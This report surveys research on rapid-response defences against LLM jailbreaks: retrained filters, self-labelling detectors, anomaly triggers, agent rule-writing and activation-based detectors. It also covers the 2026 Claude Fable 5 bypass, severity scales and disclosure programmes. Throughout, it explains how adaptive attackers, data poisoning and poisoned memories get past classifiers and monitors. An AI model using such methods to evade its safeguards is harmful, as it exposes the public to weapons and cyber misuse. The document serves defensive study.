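Retraining the filter worked best. The researchers trained it on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and as many harmless prompts, then set its threshold so that it refused no more prompts than before. After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, the average success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions. With those reductions, a jailbreak that used to succeed 240 times in 1,000 would succeed about once, and an altered version about 15 times. The text-matching rules also worked well against the original strategies, but their effectiveness dropped much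 more than the filter's against the altered ones.

Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on repeated copies of the single observed examples, 12% of attacks across both test groups still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. But some variants were faulty. One was meant to be a request for a dangerous device but was instead about building an emergency warning signal from household materials. Training a filter to block prompts like that could make it refuse harmless requests.

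To measure how often safeguards refuse harmless prompts, Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real prompts sent to ChatGPT. Every method raised the refusal rate, but retraining the filter raised it very little. This result may make retraining look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the original filter had probably never trained on that collection.

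The altered strategies were also milder than those a determined attacker might use. The researchers chose them in advance, and nobody probed the updated filter for remaining weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the update method may design attacks around it. They add that rapid updates suit harms that require many exchanges with the model. If a single reply can cause great damage, an update after the first successful attack may come too late.

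### Ten months of jailbreaks

RapidResponseBench gives the defender examples of all six strategies at once, whereas real jailbreaks gain and lose popularity over months. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023.

The timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers had archived vote counts but no record of actual use, so for each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. These prompts use only 76 distinct jailbreaks, about 39 times each on average, so many later prompts repeat wording that the detector has already processed. The other jailbreaks came mostly from online forums,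 and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

People labelled the first month of data, and the researchers trained a detector on it. Left unchanged, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The updated version labelled each week's prompts itself, treated those labels as correct, and retrained on everything collected so far. For comparison, a third version retrained on correct human labels every week. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period after the first month:

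| Detector | At a 1% false-alarm rate | At a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones. Piet and colleagues attribute this to reusable jailbreaks changing slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's.

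As with the patch detectors described earlier, the false-alarm rate matters a lot when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts would include 1,000 jailbreaks. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the updated detector would catch 997 of them and raise 999 false alarms. At the 1% rate, it would raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. They also expected self-labelling to fail against a completely unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, so they designed a second method, active monitoring, which needs no labels or training:

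1. A moderation tool checks the model's reply, and the process continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor substitutes ten other harmful requests, one at a time, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a reusable jailbreak.

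Counting different kinds of harm helps exclude prompts that work for only one request. With such a prompt, the small model tends to answer the original request instead of the substitute request, so all ten replies contain the same kind of harm.

On the main dataset, where the jailbreaks changed gradually, monitoring caught 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful reply, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The self-labelling detector did better, with an almost perfect record. But monitoring did better when the change was sudden, on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. It caught 51% of the successful prompts of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-labelling detector caught 10% and 14%.

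Monitoring starts only after the model has replied, so it can't stop the first successful use of a jailbreak. Its main purpose is to alert analysts, who can then add the new attack to the detector's training data.

### What triggers an update?

Four newer systems differ mainly in how they decide that a new attack has appeared. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an anomaly score. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on security staff to confirm each threat. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge each completed task, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical test to a series of prompts.

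| | Trigger | What changes | What the testers held back | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A prompt unlike the training data | A small set of added weights | 50 prompts for each of ten attack types | No |
| Ming and colleagues | Staff confirm a threat that the filter handles badly | The whole filter | Live traffic, separate from the examples used in the update | Not in the tests of updated filters |
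| Le and colleagues | The judge finds that a completed task was harmful | Written rules in the model's instructions | Nothing separate, but the system learns from an attack only after it has been scored | Yes, in two tests, by sending repeated queries |
| Qian and colleagues | Recent attack prompts match no known source | Later prompts go to stricter review | All data from the unseen source | The theory assumes a fixed source between switches |

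AdaptiveGuard is a small filter with 137 million weights. It turns each prompt into a list of features and measures how far they are from those of the average safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. A prompt further away than 99% of the training prompts triggers an update. Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 unsafe requests with ten kinds of jailbreak, and about 95% of them exceeded this threshold. The filter reached its best performance on held-out prompts after a median of two updates, each using one prompt, although the hardest attack type took 38.

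These results leave several gaps. The update prompts and held-out prompts all came from prompts the score had flagged, so those it missed could not lower the final result. The developers had also used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to train the filter to recognize anomalies. Every update prompt was a jailbreak, so a filter that learned to block anything unusual would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues checked that performance on ordinary prompts held steady, but this doesn't show how the filter treats harmless prompts in unusual formats.

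In another test, they updated a single filter on all ten attack types in turn, and it blocked every held-out prompt. But they describe testing each type after its own updates and don't mention retesting the earlier types at the end, so the result is weak evidence that the filter still blocks old attacks after later updates.

### A filter that updates in production

Ming and colleagues studied a filter with 1.7 billion weights that belongs to Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. From April to June 2026, the company used live traffic to find two kinds of failure. The filter can fail when people disguise a familiar kind of harm in a new way, or when the wording is ordinary but the kind of harm is new to the filter.

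Staff learn of new disguises from customers, internal tests and published research. To find new kinds of harm, the system also searches for prompts that are far in meaning from the training data and groups similar ones together. Staff review any group with at least 30 members. Once they confirm a threat, the update is mostly automatic:

1. Language models use the confirmed examples to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless ones stay on the same topic, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the whole topic.
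2. The system checks the labels and runs the current filter on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones.
3. It trains a new filter on the retained examples from this update and all earlier ones.
4. It releases the new filter if the filter scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, it tries further training or new examples, and after two failures it hands the problem to staff.

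The score is F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts and is right in 80% of its alarms scores about 85. Ming and colleagues report results for six of the threats, in the order in which the filter learned them:

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
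|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The filter lost very little performance on threats it had already learned, but learning them gave only modest protection against the next. Five earlier updates raised the score on mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the update for mathematical notation itself raised it by another 28.

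The updates also reduced false alarms. The original filter wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the update lowered this to 1.7%. For gambling, the original filter missed 57% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the update, both figures were below 2%.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Over the two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly.

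"Dealt with" means only that the new filter passed the company's own test, so attackers may still get through. The company also seems to have used the published scores to decide whether a filter was ready, which could make them slightly too high. As a check, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published attack methods whose prompts had not been used in the updates. The final filter scored between 92 and 97 on these, but the attacks were not designed against it.

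The study also tested AdaptiveGuard, whose anomaly score did much worse than in its developers' own test. The score flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts for four of the threats and never triggered an update for the two kinds of misinformation. A rival team ran this comparison, so the result deserves some caution, but it is plausible because false claims in ordinary language have no unusual wording for an anomaly score to detect.

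### Attackers who keep trying

Self-Evolving Defense protects agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a code editor, without changing the model's weights. After each task, another copy of the model checks the full record for harmful actions by the agent. If it finds any, the system writes a general rule about what to check and how to respond. For each later task, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

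Le and colleagues tested this against fixed attack prompts and against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. The automated attackers send queries to the defended agent and revise their prompts in light of its replies. The figures below are attack success rates for an agent based on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Defence | Fixed prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
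| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a fixed filter | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor, which looks up stored safety rules | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 would appear to stop about two thirds of the attacks that otherwise succeed if it were tested only on fixed prompts, but it stopped almost none of the attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo.

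Self-Evolving Defense did far better on this model, even though it began each test with no stored rules and the success rates include attacks that got through before it had learned anything. Its advantage was smaller on two other models that were already harder to attack. On GLM-5.2, X-Teaming attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Self-Evolving Defense and 10.1% against the best alternative defence. The effect on harmless work also varied. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1% on one set of tasks and stayed at 89.7% on another.

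The automated attackers could send only a limited number of queries for each harmful request. An attacker with more time, or with a copy of the stored rules, might succeed more often.

### Recognising an unfamiliar source

The detector designed by Qian and colleagues, called Persist-3, looks for a pattern across several prompts. It compares the protected model's internal activations for each prompt with stored examples from every known source, where a source means one attack method used on one model. For each source, the detector calculates

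p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the prompt) / (1 + number of stored examples).

Suppose a source has 99 stored examples and only two are as unusual as the new prompt. Then p is 3/100, which is evidence that the prompt came from somewhere else. The detector converts p into an evidence score, −ln p, which is about 3.5 here. If 49 of another source's 99 examples were as unusual as the prompt, p would be 0.5 and the score would be about 0.7.

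The detector averages these scores over the last ten prompts, separately for each source, and keeps the lowest average. It raises an alarm if that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Using the lowest average prevents an alarm when the prompts fit one known source well but differ from the others. The researchers set the threshold using only data from known sources, so the unseen source remained held out.

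Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. A version that uses the whole history of the series detected 64.8%, but old prompts can keep affecting its decisions after the attacker switches methods. After an alarm, the system can send all later prompts in the series to stricter review. When either version was added to an existing filter, the share of originally successful jailbreaks caught rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

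The method needs a series of attack prompts, so it can't help much if an attacker succeeds on the first attempt. A busy service receives prompts from many people mixed together, so the company would first have to separate out the suspicious ones, perhaps by account.

### When a filter learns from its own traffic

A filter that trains on its own labels can learn to miss an attack, even if nobody deliberately corrupts the data. Suppose 100 harmful prompts with a new disguise arrive in a week. If the filter recognises 90 of them, the next training set will label 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, and the new filter will probably recognise most such prompts. But if it recognises only 10, the other 90 enter the training set labelled as harmless, and the new filter learns to let prompts with that disguise through.

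Piet and colleagues found signs of this when they started the self-labelling detector with one week of human labels instead of a month. With weekly self-labelling, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never updated. With self-labelling every two months, it caught 96.3%, while a detector retrained on human labels caught 99.7%. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also did slightly worse than never updating it. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

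Attackers could also try to poison the training data by getting harmful prompts labelled as harmless, or by getting a harmless topic labelled as an attack so that the filter starts refusing ordinary users. Methods that generate variants of each example would spread these errors further. In RapidResponseBench, one mislabelled example could produce up to 1,000 variants.

Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation in Sangfor's system partly to prevent poisoning. Because each new filter starts from the same base model, the company can also discard a bad update without it affecting later filters. However, the release rule compares each filter only with the one before, so the score on an old threat could drop almost 5 points at every update and each filter would still pass. That didn't happen in the six reported updates, where the score on the first threat never fell below 95.

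Stored rules bring a similar risk. Le and colleagues cite research in which poisoned memories compromised agents across later sessions. Their own system's judge uses the same model as the agent and reads a record containing the attacker's text, so a prompt that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too. If it does, the system writes no rule and the attack can work again. However, staff can read written rules and delete bad ones, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights.

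### Paying people to break a finished system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the AI company Anthropic keeps a safeguard fixed and pays outsiders to look for ways past it. Participants try to find one strategy that makes the protected model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest reward was $35,000. An answer counts if its score for detail is at least half that of an answer from the same model without safeguards. A strategy that works on more than five questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

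These attackers can adapt, because they see how the system responds and can revise their approach for as long as they like. They don't get the filter's weights. For the later systems, Anthropic gave them practice questions with the scoring criteria.

Anthropic's earlier safeguard checked prompts and replies separately, and testers got past it by disguising one or both. Its replacement evaluates the whole exchange. A classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic using the protected model's internal activations, then sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a stronger classifier.

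People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with three earlier designs:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
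| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one discovered vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most secure. If its true rate were the same as that of the design in the row above, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and people would find one or none about 48% of the time. At the first design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is only roughly right. Anthropic also changed the rewards, some of the questions and the protected model between tests.

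The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on live traffic in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the rate for harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones. Under either definition, the system wrongly refused at most about 500 queries per million. The first version of these safeguards, published in 2025, refused about 3,800 per million.

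The outcome of such a search depends heavily on who takes part. In the paid programme, nobody found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system in the table. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked properly, and they recommend repeating human tests regularly. Attackers can keep searching after pre-release testing ends, as the bypass behind the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 illustrates.

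## What happened when a bypass was found in Claude Fable 5 after release?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one language model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US government restricted both models because researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone, retrained a safeguard classifier, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

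Anthropic said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. On release day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours of getting access, The Stack reported. After two more days, it sometimes worked for tasks in which the model uses software tools over several steps. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

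### From the Amazon report to the return

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

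*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as unprecedented. The Commerce Department relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had long advised companies that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

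Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon's researchers had already bypassed the old safeguards, so this description doesn't rule out a bypass of the new ones.

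On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In his letter to the company, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

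### How serious was the bypass?

The administration described the bypass as a major failure. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the export controls were meant to make it do so, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

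Anthropic described the finding as minor. It said the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

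More than 100 security specialists and other technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, said that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper. *The Once And Future Fable #3* by thezvi quotes her as saying that the finding should never have triggered an export control. Even critics of the order saw some basis for the concern behind it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security researchers who have run public attacks on AI guardrails, accepts that determined attackers can get past guardrails and that guardrails give a model limited long-term protection.

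The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers obtained, because the company named models that could do the same and an outside reader of the paper agreed that it was minor. But the comparison covers only the outputs in the report, not the most that someone could get from Fable 5 by developing the bypass further. A government worried about foreign intelligence services would want to know that maximum. The UK testers' jailbreak became more capable after two more days of work.

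### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

This result is for a known attack. If the test used the prompts from the report, it was a replay, the lowest of the four grades of newness. If Anthropic's staff applied the same technique to other software, the test was slightly harder, but it still used a technique the classifier had been trained to block. In a fresh search, someone would attack the retrained classifier and revise the prompts based on its responses. CAISI may have done this, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's overall verdict.

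Anthropic also doesn't give the number of attempts behind its "over 99%" figure. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester needs to see it block about 300 in a row, and needs more attempts if any get through. Small differences in the block rate matter when attackers try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% if the classifier blocks 99%, but only about 10% if it blocks 99.9%. CyberScoop reported the rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%". Repeated attempts are also easier to notice, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks.

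The repair may also work on variants of the bypass, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise a kind of behaviour, which a reworded prompt may still produce. But protection usually weakens as attacks become less like the training examples. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the share of attack success that remained after retraining was 16 times as large for altered jailbreak strategies as for familiar ones.

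Four further tests would show how much the repair achieved:

- People who had no part in the training write variants of the technique after Anthropic has fixed the classifier, and report results separately for close and distant variants.
- An automated attacker searches for a way past the new classifier, and the testers count the queries it needs.
- The UK testers run their earlier jailbreak on both versions, to see whether the repair helped against a different technique or made the safeguards worse.
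- A large sample of harmless coding requests goes through both versions, to measure the increase in false alarms.

Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published results from an independent test of other jailbreak techniques in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques, running 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

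This is good evidence that known techniques and simple combinations of them seldom bypass Fable 5's safeguards across a wide range of requests. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) So a model with a perfect result in this search can still have a universal jailbreak. The search also didn't look for narrow bypasses like Amazon's, which would not meet the three-quarters threshold.

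In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI models that included Fable 5.2, a newer version of the model. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This general finding concerns a different field from the Amazon bypass, but it is another reason to measure how safeguards hold up over many attempts.

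### The safety margin

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained even before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

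Some of these false alarms are deliberate. The same request can help a company find flaws in its own software or help a criminal find flaws in someone else's. Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk uses that are also part of security professionals' work, such as developing exploits
- low-risk uses that mostly help defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find
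- benign uses, such as debugging.

Anthropic wants the classifier to block the first two groups. The classifier also blocks a large fraction of the third and some of the fourth, and Anthropic calls this extra zone the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

A wider margin can stop some attacks that nobody has seen. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100 and blocks everything from 70 up. A harmful request scores 90, but a new disguise lowers its score to 60, so it gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 50, the classifier blocks the disguised request without being trained on the disguise. An attacker now has to find a disguise that lowers the score by more than 40 points instead of 20. But the classifier also blocks an ordinary debugging request that scores 55, and a disguise that lowers the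 harmful request's score to 20 still gets through.

Anthropic says the margin has a second benefit, because a weak jailbreak may unblock only requests inside it, which are unlikely to do harm, and leave dangerous ones blocked. It says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind. Anthropic supports the argument with diagrams but has not published measurements of how many unfamiliar attacks each increase in the margin stops.

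The margin is especially costly for defenders, whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Between April and July, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. It tested three levels of access to another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each:

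| Access | Attempts with a block | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 46 | 4 |
| Verified teams that carry out authorised attacks | 0 | 34 |

The test measured how the safeguards treat undisguised requests for multistage operations, so it isn't evidence about jailbreaks. It does show how much capability the classifier withholds, and that Anthropic can adjust that amount for each user instead of choosing one threshold for everyone. However, checking users gives attackers another way to get past the safeguards, because they could try to obtain or steal a verified account.

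### Rating the next jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that need no special response, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four criteria:

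- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. The gain is measured against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can become less serious as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been a serious capability before the flaw became public in 2021, but ordinary scanners now detect it.

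The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed different criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by CNAS's Ben Hayum, recommends judging a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out with tools. Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion means how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

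An industry framework followed in November. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a scale with four components, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. The three proposals overlap a good deal:

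| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How easy is it to use in an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
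| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth | No separate criterion |

The CNAS depth criterion would have been useful for assessing the UK testers' jailbreak, which worked first for single answers and later for some longer tasks. Anthropic's "ease of weaponization" criterion separates a technique that works on the first try from one that needs an expert and many retries. CNAS covers that difference only loosely.

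None of these scales would have settled the argument over the Amazon bypass by itself. On Anthropic's account, the bypass added no capability, so it would score CJS-0 however easily others could repeat it. If it really opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, the capability gain would probably get the top score. Someone has to measure that gain, and a developer has an interest in a low result. CNAS proposes a standing government process for this, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the attack, try variants, and test it on other companies' models. This is the stronger part of its proposal because it would give officials an independent measurement before they decide what to do.

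The moving baseline also has a drawback. FAR.AI's search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. If assessors treat everything a jailbroken rival can do as already available, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity rating of bypasses at all the others. The lower rating may correctly describe the extra harm from one more bypass, but it gives developers less reason to fix a weakness they share.

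### Reporting new bypasses

A developer can't rate or repair a bypass until someone reports it. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty had excluded jailbreaks and directed people to report them by email. Participants in a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, looked for universal jailbreaks, but they had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings or cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. Anthropic also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and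 said it would begin deploying a first response to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

Most other developers offered less. As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and prefers users to report them through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

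They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and the government, and let researchers publish after a limited period. It would work like CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Its success will depend on whether developers act on those reports.
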